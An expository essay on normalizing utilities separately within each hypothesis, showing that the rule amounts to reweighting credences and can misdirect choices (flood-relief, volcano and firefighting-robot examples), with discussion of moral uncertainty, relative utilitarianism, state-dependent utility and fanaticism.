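# Normalizing Utility Separately Within Each Hypothesis: How the Rule Works and How It Can Be Exploited

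## What does it mean to normalize values within each hypothesis?

Per-hypothesis range normalization is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. An agent that follows it lists the hypotheses that might be true and rescales the values of its options within each one, so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then averages each option's scores across the hypotheses, weighting each score by its confidence in that hypothesis. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, the agent averages the values without rescaling them, so a hypothesis under which thousands of lives depend on the choice counts for more than an equally likely one under which only a few do.

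The rescaling step comes from welfare economics and moral philosophy, where it is used to add up values that have no obvious common unit. Some welfare economists use it to combine different people's preferences, and some moral philosophers use it to combine the verdicts of rival moral theories. The rule applies the same step to hypotheses about the world, such as where a river will flood or which disease a patient has. Values under different hypotheses can have a common measure, as a life saved in the north and a life saved in the south plainly do, and an agent that rescales each hypothesis separately discards it.

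### Options, hypotheses and expected utility

An option is something the agent can do, and the menu is the set of options available in a decision. A hypothesis, or world, is one way things might be. The hypotheses are mutually exclusive and together cover everything the agent considers possible. A partition is a particular way of dividing those possibilities into hypotheses. The agent's credence in a hypothesis is its degree of belief in it, a number from 0 to 1, and its credences across the hypotheses sum to 1. A utility function assigns a number to each option in each hypothesis, with higher numbers for better results.

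Write p(h) for the credence in hypothesis h, and u(a, h) for the utility of option a if h is true. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σ p(h) × u(a, h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, this is the orthodox standard for choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Johanna Thoma spells out what it demands: an agent should choose an action for which the weighted sum is as large as possible.

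Suppose a relief agency has one truck and must send it out before anyone knows where a river will burst its banks. The agency's credence is 0.6 that the flood will be in the north and 0.4 that it will be in the south. A truck sent north saves two hundred people if the flood is there and nobody otherwise. The southern district is smaller, so a truck sent south saves one hundred people or nobody. Sending the truck has no effect on the river, so the credences are the same whichever way it goes. With utility measured in hundreds of lives:

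| | Flood in the north (credence 0.6) | Flood in the south (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck north | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Truck south | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The truck should go north, where it saves 120 people in expectation against 40.

### Why the zero and the unit matter

In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, utility numbers come from preferences among gambles, and their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Suppose Alice likes coffee best, then tea, then water, and is indifferent between tea for certain and a coin toss between coffee and water. Tea then lies halfway between the other two on her scale, but her preferences don't determine whether water is at 0 or 50, or whether coffee is 1 point above it or 1,000. Multiplying all her utilities by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, describes her preferences equally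 well. In the notation of *Comparing Utilities*, a utility function U(x) has many equivalent forms aU(x) + b, where a is positive.

The freedom is harmless as long as the same scale applies to every hypothesis. If the relief agency counts lives individually instead of in hundreds, every utility in the table and both expected utilities grow by a factor of 100, so the truck still goes north.

With a separate scale for each hypothesis, things go differently. Let the agency multiply the utilities in hypothesis h by its own factor α(h) and add its own constant β(h). The average becomes

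Σ p(h) × α(h) × u(a, h) + Σ p(h) × β(h).

The second sum is the same for every option, so the choice of zero points doesn't affect the ranking. The factors do affect it, because each one multiplies a credence. If the agency counts northern lives in hundreds and southern lives one by one, the truck sent north still has an average of 1.2, but the truck sent south now has 0.4 × 100 = 40. The decision therefore changes from north to south, even though the ranking of the two trucks within each column of the table is still correct.

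That mistake is easy to avoid with lives, but much harder to avoid when the hypotheses disagree about what is valuable, as rival moral theories do. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophical paper on placing such theories on one scale, gives an example. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. Someone unsure between them could set the units so that the two theories agree about worlds containing one person. In a world of billions, the stakes are then far larger on the total view than on the average view, so the total view determines almost every choice that affects population size, even if the person thinks it much less likely to be true. If the units are instead set so that the theories agree about worlds of 10^100 people, the average view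 determines almost everything. The change comes entirely from the choice of units, since each theory's preferences are the same in both cases.

A normalization method sets the unit of each utility function by selecting, from the function's many equivalent forms, the one with a feature that all the selected forms share. In range normalization, each selected form has a lowest value of 0 and a highest value of 1.

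### The rule in symbols

Let m(h) be the utility of the worst option on the menu if h is true, and M(h) the utility of the best. The range of h is the difference between them, R(h) = M(h) − m(h). To score an option within a hypothesis, the agent subtracts the worst option's utility and divides by the range:

score(a, h) = [u(a, h) − m(h)] / R(h).

It then multiplies each score by the credence in the hypothesis and adds up:

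N(a) = Σ p(h) × score(a, h).

The agent chooses the option with the highest N. Changing the zero or the unit inside a hypothesis now has no effect, because an added constant cancels in the subtraction and a multiplying factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The careless agency in the last example would get the same scores as the careful one.

In the flood example, the range is 2 if the flood is in the north and 1 if it is in the south. Sending the truck north scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so N = 0.6. Sending it south scores 0 and 1, so N = 0.4. Sending the truck north ranks first under both normalization and expected utility, but its lead shrinks from a factor of 3 under expected utility to a factor of 1.5 under normalization.

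The procedure resembles range voting, in which every voter scores each candidate from 0 to 1 and the candidate with the highest total wins. Each hypothesis corresponds to a kind of voter, and its credence corresponds to the number of voters of that kind. Economists who normalize between persons call the result relative utilitarianism. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives axioms under which a society should average its members' beliefs and add up their utilities after rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1. Each person in that model has one utility function that applies in every state of the world, so normalizing it preserves how the person compares a loss in one state with a gain in another. The per-hypothesis rule is unusual because an agent that normalizes each hypothesis separately gives up these comparisons.

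The formula fails when all the options are equally good in some hypothesis, because the range is then zero and the formula would divide by it. Suppose the river might not flood at all, in which case neither truck saves anyone, and let the credences be 0.3 for a northern flood, 0.2 for a southern flood and 0.5 for no flood. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give every option a 0 when a person is indifferent among all of them, and Brandl does the same. Ted Lockhart, who proposed the same rescaling for moral theories, counted all the options as maximally right, which amounts to giving every option a 1. *Statistical normalization methods* leaves the original utilities unchanged, on the ground that the scaling of an indifferent theory makes no difference. That is correct, so the choice among these conventions doesn't affect how the options compare. The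 northern and southern trucks total 0.3 and 0.2 with zeros, and 0.8 and 0.7 with ones, so the northern truck scores higher either way. The zero convention is the simplest, since it amounts to ignoring the hypothesis.

If the range is tiny but not zero, normalizing stretches it to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the road north is longer, so that truck north burns slightly more fuel. This hardly affects the scores in a flood, but if the river stays within its banks it is the only difference between the options. Truck south is then the best option in the dry world and scores 1 there, while truck north scores 0. The totals become 0.3 for north and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 for south, so the truck goes south. The small difference in fuel has raised the dry world's share of the influence from zero to half. In expected utility, north still leads by 0.6 to 0.2, less the price of the fuel.

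Normalization is narrow when the agent takes the best and worst options from the menu in front of it, as in the formula above. *Statistical normalization methods* borrows this terminology from Amartya Sen. Broad normalization fixes one scale for each hypothesis across all the menus the agent might face, and some writers favour it as a remedy for the defects of narrow normalization.

### Normalizing is a way of changing the credences

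A little algebra turns the rule into something more familiar. Leave out any hypothesis with zero range, since it cannot affect the ranking, and split the fraction in the formula into two parts:

N(a) = Σ [p(h) / R(h)] × u(a, h) − Σ p(h) × m(h) / R(h).

The second sum doesn't mention a, so it is the same for every option and cannot affect which one comes out on top. In the first sum, each utility appears in its original units, multiplied by the credence divided by the range. These multipliers generally don't sum to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, W = Σ p(h) / R(h), makes them do so. Call the result the effective weight of the hypothesis:

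q(h) = [p(h) / R(h)] / W.

N(a) equals W × Σ q(h) × u(a, h), minus a constant. Since W is positive, the option with the highest N also has the highest expected utility under the weights q. For a fixed menu and partition, following the rule is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility with each credence replaced by an effective weight.

Credence divided by range is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 for the northern flood and 0.4 / 1 = 0.4 for the southern flood. Dividing each by their total, 0.7, gives effective weights of 0.43 and 0.57. An agency that normalizes therefore acts as if the flood were more likely in the south, even though it considers a northern flood more likely than not. On this menu, it still sends the truck to the right place, because under the effective weights truck north is worth 0.43 × 2 = 0.86 and truck south is worth 0.57. Multiplying both figures by 0.7 returns the normalized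 scores of 0.6 and 0.4, up to rounding.

The effective weight of a hypothesis falls as the stakes in it rise. If the northern district were ten times as populous and the truck could save two thousand people there, the range would be 20, and the effective weight of the northern flood would drop from 0.43 to about 0.07. The normalized score of truck north would stay at 0.6, because each northern life would count for a tenth of what it did before, which cancels the tenfold increase in the number of lives. The most that a hypothesis can add to any option's total is its credence, however much is at stake in it. People who worry about improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes may welcome that limit, but it applies to probable hypotheses too. A hypothesis in which almost nothing is at stake also still distributes its full credence between the best and worst options, as the dry river showed.

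When every hypothesis has the same range, the effective weights equal the credences, and the rule is equivalent to expected utility maximization. The two can disagree only when the ranges differ. Because the ranges depend on the menu of options, adding an option that nobody would choose, such as a dam in the flood example, can change the effective weights.

### With two options, the rule is a majority vote

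The rule is especially simple when there are only two options, a and b. In any hypothesis where they differ in value, the better option scores 1 and the worse scores 0. Hypotheses in which they tie add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the choice. Ties aside, N(a) is the agent's total credence in the hypotheses where a is better, and N(b) is its total credence in the hypotheses where b is better. The agent therefore picks the option that is more likely to be better, regardless of how much the options differ in value under each hypothesis.

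In the original flood example, the likelier flood was also the one in which more people could be saved, so a majority vote and expected utility gave the same answer. If the credences are swapped, so that the north has 0.4 and the south 0.6, truck north still has the higher expected utility, 0.8 against 0.6. But its normalized score is only 0.4 against 0.6, so under the rule the truck goes south, and twenty fewer people are saved in expectation. With the original numbers of lives, truck north has the higher expected utility whenever the credence in a northern flood is above one third, but it has the higher normalized score only when that credence is above one half, so the two methods conflict between one third and one half. This interval widens as the stakes become more unequal. If truck north could save 9,900 people, against the same hundred in the south, it would have the higher expected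 utility at any credence above 1%, while the threshold under the rule would still be one half.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, call this way of choosing My Favorite Option. It tells an agent to do whatever is most likely to be permissible, where an option is permissible if no alternative is better. They reject the rule, using a case in which an agent has 51% credence in a moral theory on which the choice is a minor matter and 49% credence in a theory on which one of the two options is gravely wrong. Following the likelier theory would mean accepting a 49% chance of serious wrongdoing to avoid a 51% chance of a trivial wrong, which they consider reckless. My Favorite Option ignores degrees of value altogether. Normalization is meant to take them into account, but it gives the same answer as My Favorite Option when there are only two options.

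Social choice theory has a grimmer version, which Peitler and Schlag take from the economist David Pearce. Someone must choose between x and y on behalf of five kindergarten children. Four of the children get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y cures and x does not. Four children are better off with x, but no sane person would choose it. If we replace the five children with five equally likely hypotheses, x brings one extra toy in four of them and the death of a child in the fifth. The rule then gives x a score of 0.8 and y 0.2.

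*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) examines whether a majority vote between two policies agrees with a calculation of total welfare. A majority picks policy B over policy A if more than half of the population gets higher utility from B. Whether B also maximizes welfare depends on the joint distribution of the two utilities across the population, and the paper finds no informative connection between the two procedures unless that distribution is restricted. The same is true if we replace population shares with credences. A 60% chance that one option is better than another is no evidence about which has the higher expected utility, unless the agent also knows something about the sizes of the gains and losses. Normalizing within each hypothesis discards those sizes, even though the agent may well know them.

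A third option can restore some of the lost information. MacAskill and Ord describe a doctor, Susan, whose patient has one of two conditions, each with probability one half. Drug A cures the first condition completely but kills a patient who has the second, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. My Favorite Option rules out drug B because it is certain not to be the best choice. If a complete cure has a utility of 100, an almost complete cure 95 and death 0, drugs A and C have normalized scores of 0.5 each and drug B has 0.95, so normalization recommends drug B. Expected utility does too, because the range is 100 under both hypotheses. Normalization keeps the information about where an option falls between the best and the worst in each hypothesis, and drops only the information about how the distance between best and worst compares across hypotheses. With two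 options, none falls in between, so normalization leaves only the vote.

### Probabilities, and utilities that vary with the state

Economists encountered the effective-weight identity when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their choices. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage had hoped that a person's willingness to bet would reveal her probabilities. But a bet also reflects how much she values the prize in the circumstances where she wins it. Economists call utility state-dependent when the same payoff is worth more in one state of the world than in another. Their "states" correspond to hypotheses in this report.

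Tsakas (2023) describes the problem in *Belief identification by proxy*. Suppose a person has certain probabilities and utilities and maximizes expected utility. If we multiply her utilities in each state by a factor chosen for that state, and divide the state's probability by the same factor, every option keeps the same expected utility and she makes the same choices. The factors only have to be chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1, so her behaviour fits infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities equally well. In an example from Baccelli's (2019) *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, a person who is indifferent about which side of a bet to take seems to consider the event 50% likely, but her indifference fits a probability of one third just as well if prizes are worth twice as much to her when the event happens.

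Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery must be 0.9. But she would enjoy money more with a healthy husband to share it with. If a dollar would be worth nine times as much to her if he recovered, the same indifference implies a credence of 0.5.

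Assuming that utility is the same in every state removes the ambiguity, but it is only an assumption. The economist Edi Karni, quoted by Baccelli, describes it as a convention that "lacks choice-behavioral implications". Savage knew of the problem and wrote to Robert Aumann that "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". The proposed solutions use evidence beyond ordinary choices, or enlarge the set of things to bet on. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, point out that those hypothetical probabilities are arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and they develop another set of axioms that does. Tsakas has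 the woman bet on a related matter. Suppose her husband received either an experimental drug or a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which it was, so her bets about the drug, conditional on his recovering or not, aren't distorted. Her credence in his recovery follows from these bets by the ordinary rules of probability.

Even if choices can never separate probability from utility, this doesn't justify normalization. It doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether a northern life is worth as much as a southern one, or that dividing by the range is as legitimate as any other convention. The result only concerns what an observer can infer from watching someone choose, whereas the relief agency has a forecast of 0.6 and can count lives in either district. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, makes a similar reply to theorists who regard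 the ambiguity as harmless because it never affects predictions of choice. He argues that beliefs have other uses. An investor who consults a property expert about future house prices wants to know what the expert really believes, so that she can make her own decisions. Likewise, if the neighbouring province asks how likely a northern flood is, the agency should answer 0.6, not its effective weight of 0.43.

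The analogy with state-dependent utility also fails when the available options change. Three agencies face the original two trucks. The first has credence 0.6 in a northern flood and normalizes. The second has credence 0.43 and maximizes the expected number of lives saved. The third has credence 0.6 and maximizes expected utility, but values a northern life at half a southern one. All three value the options in the same proportions and choose truck north. If a bridge on the northern road then closes to heavy vehicles, truck north can carry only half its load and save one hundred people instead of two hundred. The second and third agencies switch to truck south, because their probabilities and values haven't changed and truck north is now less useful. The first agency still chooses truck north. Both ranges are now 1, so its effective weight for a northern flood has risen from 0.43 to 0.6,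 even though the bridge closure is no evidence about where the flood will be.

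## Why would anyone normalize this way?

The strongest reasons for normalizing come from moral uncertainty, where an agent doesn't know which moral theory is correct. Many philosophers think such an agent should treat moral theories much as expected utility theory treats hypotheses, an approach called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. For each option, the agent multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by its credence in that theory, then adds up the products. It chooses the option with the largest sum.

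The sum requires a common unit, and moral theories don't supply one, as the example of total and average utilitarianism showed. Some philosophers, including John Broome, think we can rarely compare what is at stake under different theories.

### Equal stakes for theories and for people

In *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), Ted Lockhart proposed to fill the gap by stipulation. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, the agent treats the best action available in a situation as equally right under every theory, and does the same with the worst. This is narrow range normalization with theories in place of hypotheses. Suppose a lie would spare a friend some embarrassment. A utilitarian may see little at stake and a Kantian a great deal, but under Lockhart's principle the distance between lying and telling the truth is 1 on both views. In his *Review of Ted Lockhart,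 Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Sepielli (2006) found it implausible to treat theories equally when different amounts of rightness are at stake.

Stuart Armstrong gives an intuitive interpretation of the range in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*. It is the most utility you would give up to stop your nemesis, who wants the opposite of everything you want, from making your decision for you. Lockhart's principle makes that amount the same for every theory.

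Normalizing each person's utility in the same way, which economists call the zero-one rule, leads to relative utilitarianism. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999) derives it by weakening the axioms of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow had proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings satisfies certain reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. One condition, a version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes society's ranking of x and y depend only on how each person ranks x against y, so society can't consider how strongly anyone prefers x. Dhillon and Mertens dropped that restriction and showed that, for preferences over lotteries, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the remaining axioms. To measure intensity, they accepted that society's ranking of x and y may depend partly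 on other options. They argue that we can tell from a person's preferences how strongly she favours x over y only if we also compare x and y with something else.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule differently. They start from John Harsanyi's theorem that if society and all its members satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Karni and Weymark add an axiom of impartiality, which requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on a scale of probabilities. If moving from one lottery to another is worth as much to someone as a 30-percentage-point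 rise in the chance of getting her best outcome instead of her worst, her preference has strength 0.3. With that measure, the weights on the zero-one utilities must be equal.

The measure sets the distance from worst to best to be the same for everyone. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as having equal capacities for wellbeing even if they don't. They defend it as a moral judgement, quoting the economist Lionel Robbins, for whom equal capacity rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". So the theorems show what follows if we decide, for moral reasons, to count people's ranges as equal, not that the ranges are equal. Anyone applying the rule to something other than people needs other reasons for doing so.

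### Equal say

For moral theories, the reason to normalize this way is the principle of equal say, which holds that two theories in which an agent has equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over its decisions. In *Statistical normalization methods*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord base the principle on a wish to stay neutral between theories. In their view, a method for handling moral uncertainty shouldn't regularly recommend acts that are terrible by the standards of a theory the agent is very confident in, whichever theory that is.

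Their example is an agent who has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a near-absolutist view, on which it is wrong to lie unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. The natural way to compare the two is to assume that they agree about the value of a life. But then a lie is as bad in expectation as losing 10^−6 × 10^100 = 10^94 lives, so the agent must not lie even to save billions of people, although it is almost certain that the view forbidding the lie is false.

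To make "equal say" precise, they begin with a theory that has no say at all, one that ranks every option equally. A theory's influence is then its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. Write a theory's utilities as a list with one number per option, say (0, 2, 10). The indifferent theories are the lists with the same number in every place. Under the maximum norm, the distance between two lists is the largest gap between corresponding entries. The indifferent list nearest to (0, 2, 10) is (5, 5, 5), at a distance of 5, because any other constant would be further from either the 0 or the 10. In general the nearest constant is halfway between the best and worst utilities, and the distance is

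min over c of max over a of |u(a) − c| = (M − m) / 2 = R / 2.

Giving all theories the same distance from indifference therefore means giving them the same range, so the maximum norm leads to range normalization.

Other norms give different normalizations. Euclidean distance, for example, gives variance normalization, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer. Geometry alone doesn't determine which norm measures influence. The maximum norm also has the weakness that it depends only on the two extremes, so (0, 2, 10) and (0, 9, 10) are equally far from indifference. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, includes this kind of arbitrariness among his objections to Lockhart.

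The weakness matters most in the broad version, which fixes one scale across all the decisions an agent might face. In another case from the paper, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permissible or wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On the absolutist theory, the difference between lying and telling the truth spans the whole range. On the utilitarian theory, her family's lives are a minute fraction of the range. Under the broad version, Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. Equal say was meant to prevent this kind of result. The narrow version avoids it here because, with only two options, it picks the one favored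 by the theories with more total credence, and Sophie has 99% credence in utilitarianism.

### Tom, Eve and the size of the universe

All of this concerns rival theories or different people. The idea of normalizing within hypotheses about the world came from a puzzle about how moral theories should share influence when the facts are uncertain too. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Dai (2014) imagined two people who don't know how large the universe is. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. Both think it equally likely that the universe can support 10^120 computations or 3^^^3, a number too large to write with ordinary exponents. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million,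 and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms because money is worth far more to him in a large universe, where there is far more to gain.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that a person uncertain between moral theories should imagine a parliament, where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it and the delegates bargain over what she does. Dai noticed that such delegates would make the same deal as Tom and Eve, trading votes in one kind of universe for votes in another. He said cosmologists' best guess was that our universe is of the small kind. The delegates who care about astronomical waste, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused, would therefore have already traded away their votes here, and the person should now care very little about astronomical waste. This made Dai more sceptical of the parliament. He also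 saw that if the trades were forbidden, the person could end up with an option that every one of her theories ranks below some alternative. He returned to the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*.

Normalization can produce the same result without any bargaining. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong suggested dividing each utility function by the difference between the expected utility of its own best policy and that of picking one of the rival functions at random and obeying it. Dai replied in the comments that if an agent calculates these differences while unsure how large the universe is, it will later put almost all of its effort into total utilitarianism if the universe turns out to be larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out to be smaller.

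The effect is easy to calculate if we use ranges instead of Armstrong's gap. Suppose total utilitarianism has 1,000,000 at stake in a large universe and 1 in a small one, while egoism has 1 at stake in each. The agent has credence one half in each theory and in each size, and will learn the size before it acts. The best policy therefore does the best thing in each world and the worst policy does the worst, so a theory's overall range is the credence-weighted average of its ranges in the separate worlds, as Armstrong's earlier post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out. This average is 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500,000.5 for total utilitarianism and 1 for egoism. Dividing the stakes by these averages gives the middle two rows of the table.

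| | Large universe | Small universe |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism, original stakes | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Egoism, original stakes | 1 | 1 |
| Total utilitarianism, one normalization | about 2 | about 0.000002 |
| Egoism, one normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Total utilitarianism, separate normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Egoism, separate normalization | 1 | 1 |

With a single normalization, total utilitarianism outweighs egoism by two to one in the large universe, enough to win any all-or-nothing conflict there. In the small universe it has almost no weight. Influence is divided between the two theories much as it is between Tom and Eve, though nobody negotiated it.

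Armstrong's reply to Dai was to "stratify". Let X stand for whatever the agent is unsure about, such as the size of the universe. For each possible value x, the agent computes a separate gap,

N(U, x) = E[U | policy π, X = x] − E[U | policy π′, X = x],

and divides the utility by that gap whenever X = x. If π is the best policy and π′ the worst, the gap is the range within one world, and the result is per-hypothesis range normalization for each moral theory. The bottom two rows of the table show what happens: both theories have a stake of 1 whichever universe turns out to be real, so learning its size no longer shifts influence from one to the other. If the agent is certain of a single theory, the same procedure still rescales that theory's values world by world.

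Armstrong immediately saw a defect. The procedure divides by a different number in each world, so the expected value of the rescaled utility no longer matches the original utility divided by one overall factor. He also noted that total utilitarianism now gets less weight in large universes and more in small ones. He asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it.

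The defect is serious because separate normalization can reverse a theory's own preferences. Suppose one policy secures a tenth of the stakes for total utilitarianism in the large universe and nothing in the small one, while another secures a fifth of the stakes in the small universe and nothing in the large one. Total utilitarianism values the first at 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000 and the second at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. After separate normalization, the values are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent using the normalized values would therefore choose the second policy, even though total utilitarianism values the first 500,000 times as much.

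Separate normalization also removes any reason to make Tom and Eve's deal. Suppose the agent can divide its resources between the two theories in any proportion, with benefits proportional to the share. An equal split in both universes has an expected value of 0.5 for egoism and about 250,000 for total utilitarianism. If egoism is instead allocated everything in the small universe and a tenth in the large one, these values rise to 0.55 and 450,000, so the new arrangement is better by both theories' standards. Under separate normalization the two arrangements have the same score, because within each universe one theory's gain is the other's loss, and the two count equally. Armstrong's reply stops new information from shifting influence between the theories, but it does so by discarding the difference in stakes that would make a trade worthwhile for both.

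### The argument from fanaticism

Some people want to discard differences in stakes, at least when the stakes are enormous. They worry about fanaticism, where a hypothesis with tiny credence settles a decision because so much would be at stake if it were true. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms in time. Someone has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where it would save two people in expectation. Its version of deontology, a theory of moral duties, gives it a near-absolute obligation to rescue the person it can see.

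The robot has 0.99 credence in utilitarianism, which values the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It has 0.01 credence in deontology, which values them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected choiceworthiness of the left room is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99. For the right room it is −11.98, so the robot goes right because of a theory that it gives a 1% chance. With range normalization, the scores are 0.99 for the left room and 0.01 for the right, so the robot goes left.

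The protection holds quite generally, because a hypothesis h can never add more than its credence, p(h), to an option's total. If one option leads another by more than p(h) under the other hypotheses combined, h cannot reverse the ranking, however many lives would be at stake if h were true. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million can affect which of two options ranks higher only if their totals from the other hypotheses are within a millionth of each other. Expected utility has no such limit, because for any credence above zero, some stake is large enough to outweigh everything else.

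But improbable hypotheses with high stakes often ought to decide what we do. Suppose volcanologists think a volcano has a 1% chance of erupting this week, and an eruption would kill all 5,000 people in the village below unless the authorities evacuate them. Evacuation would save 50 lives in expectation but keep everyone away from home for a week. Under the rule, leaving everyone at home scores 0.99, because it is the better option if the volcano stays quiet, and the rule ignores how small its advantage is in that case. Evacuating the village isn't fanatical, yet the rule limits the influence of the eruption hypothesis in the same way that it limits the influence of near-absolutism about lying.

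Szabo and colleagues share the worry about fanaticism but don't think that normalization answers it. They argue that some theories really do attach enormous weight to certain acts, as international law does when it prohibits torture whatever the consequences, so the difference in scale cannot simply be "normalised away". They assume that the theories already share a scale and change how the agent averages across them, for example by ranking options by a weighted median. On this view, fanaticism is a fault in how the agent combines the stakes, but normalization tries to correct it by altering the stakes themselves.

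### Do the reasons carry over to worlds?

Whether the case for normalizing theories is also a case for normalizing worlds depends on where the agent's values come from.

Lockhart's reasoning is strongest when the agent faces theories with no common unit. The agent can't calculate an average without some convention, so it loses no information by adopting one. *Statistical normalization methods* suggests that the same might hold for goods that are hard to compare, such as when a government weighs an economic programme's benefits to people against its damage to the environment. The agent still needs a reason to equalize ranges rather than some other measure of spread, but equalizing some measure is reasonable.

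An agent with one utility function and several hypotheses about the world is in a different position. The relief agency counts lives in the north and the south in the same unit, so it needs no convention to compare them. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons computer scientists give for normalizing when they study voting and the division of goods, and hardly any of them applies to the agency. One reason is that the result shouldn't depend on arbitrary scales, but the agency uses the same scale in every column of its table. Another is that normalizing gives each voter an equal say, but the agency's hypotheses aren't voters. A third is that normalizing stops people from gaining by exaggeration. Without it, a rule that maximizes the sum of reported utilities gives every item to someone who reports the highest number for each. The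 agency faces this problem only when a person describes a hypothesis to it and exaggerates the stakes, as in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying him. The risk of exaggeration gives the agency a reason to doubt the stranger, but no reason to rescale a flood forecast.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's values depend on which world is actual. Suppose the agency's only driver has 0.4 credence in the teachings of a strict sect that forbids all travel on its holy day, which is today. If the sect is right, nothing matters except staying at home. If it is wrong, saving lives is what matters, and she can save two hundred people by driving north if the flood is there, or one hundred by driving south if it is there. She gives credence 0.24 to the sect's being wrong and the flood's being in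 the north, and 0.36 to the sect's being wrong and the flood's being in the south. Obedience and lives have no obvious common unit, so the argument for normalizing religious against secular values is about as good as it was for moral theories. But the two flood hypotheses still share a unit, lives saved. If the sect is wrong, the flood has a 0.4 probability of being in the north and 0.6 of being in the south, so driving north saves 0.4 × 200 = 80 people in expectation and driving south saves 0.6 × 100 = 60.

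If she normalizes once for each set of values, driving north scores 1 under her secular values, driving south 0.75 and staying at home 0. Weighted by credence, the totals are 0.6 for north, 0.45 for south and 0.4 for home, so she drives north. If she instead normalizes within each of the three worlds, the totals are 0.24 for north, 0.36 for south and 0.4 for home, so she stays at home, although she thinks the sect is probably wrong. Splitting the secular possibility into two worlds divides its influence between them and puts south ahead of north, contrary to her own secular values. The lack of a common unit justifies normalizing between sets of values, but not between worlds that she judges by the same values.

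How much something is worth to a person can depend on the state of the world even if her values stay the same. In Tsakas's example, a woman would enjoy money more if her husband recovered. She can compare a dollar in the two states by how much she would enjoy it in each, so her utilities already have a common unit.

### Can an agent be unfair to a world?

The terms "equal say" and "equity" appeal to fairness, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord themselves object that fairness concerns how we treat people, and "one cannot be unfair to a theory". Someone might be called unfair to Kantianism for giving it too little credence, but it isn't unfair if Kantianism loses out in a calculation because little is at stake according to it. If a decision is unimportant according to a theory, the calculation should presumably reflect that.

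The objection is even stronger when the rule is applied to worlds instead of moral theories. Moral theories have adherents, and Szabo and colleagues appeal to them, arguing that a society is unlikely to trust a machine that ignores the moral outlook of most of its members. A northern flood has no adherents, and although the agency could treat people in the north unfairly, it would hardly treat them more fairly by counting each of their lives for less because there are more of them to save.

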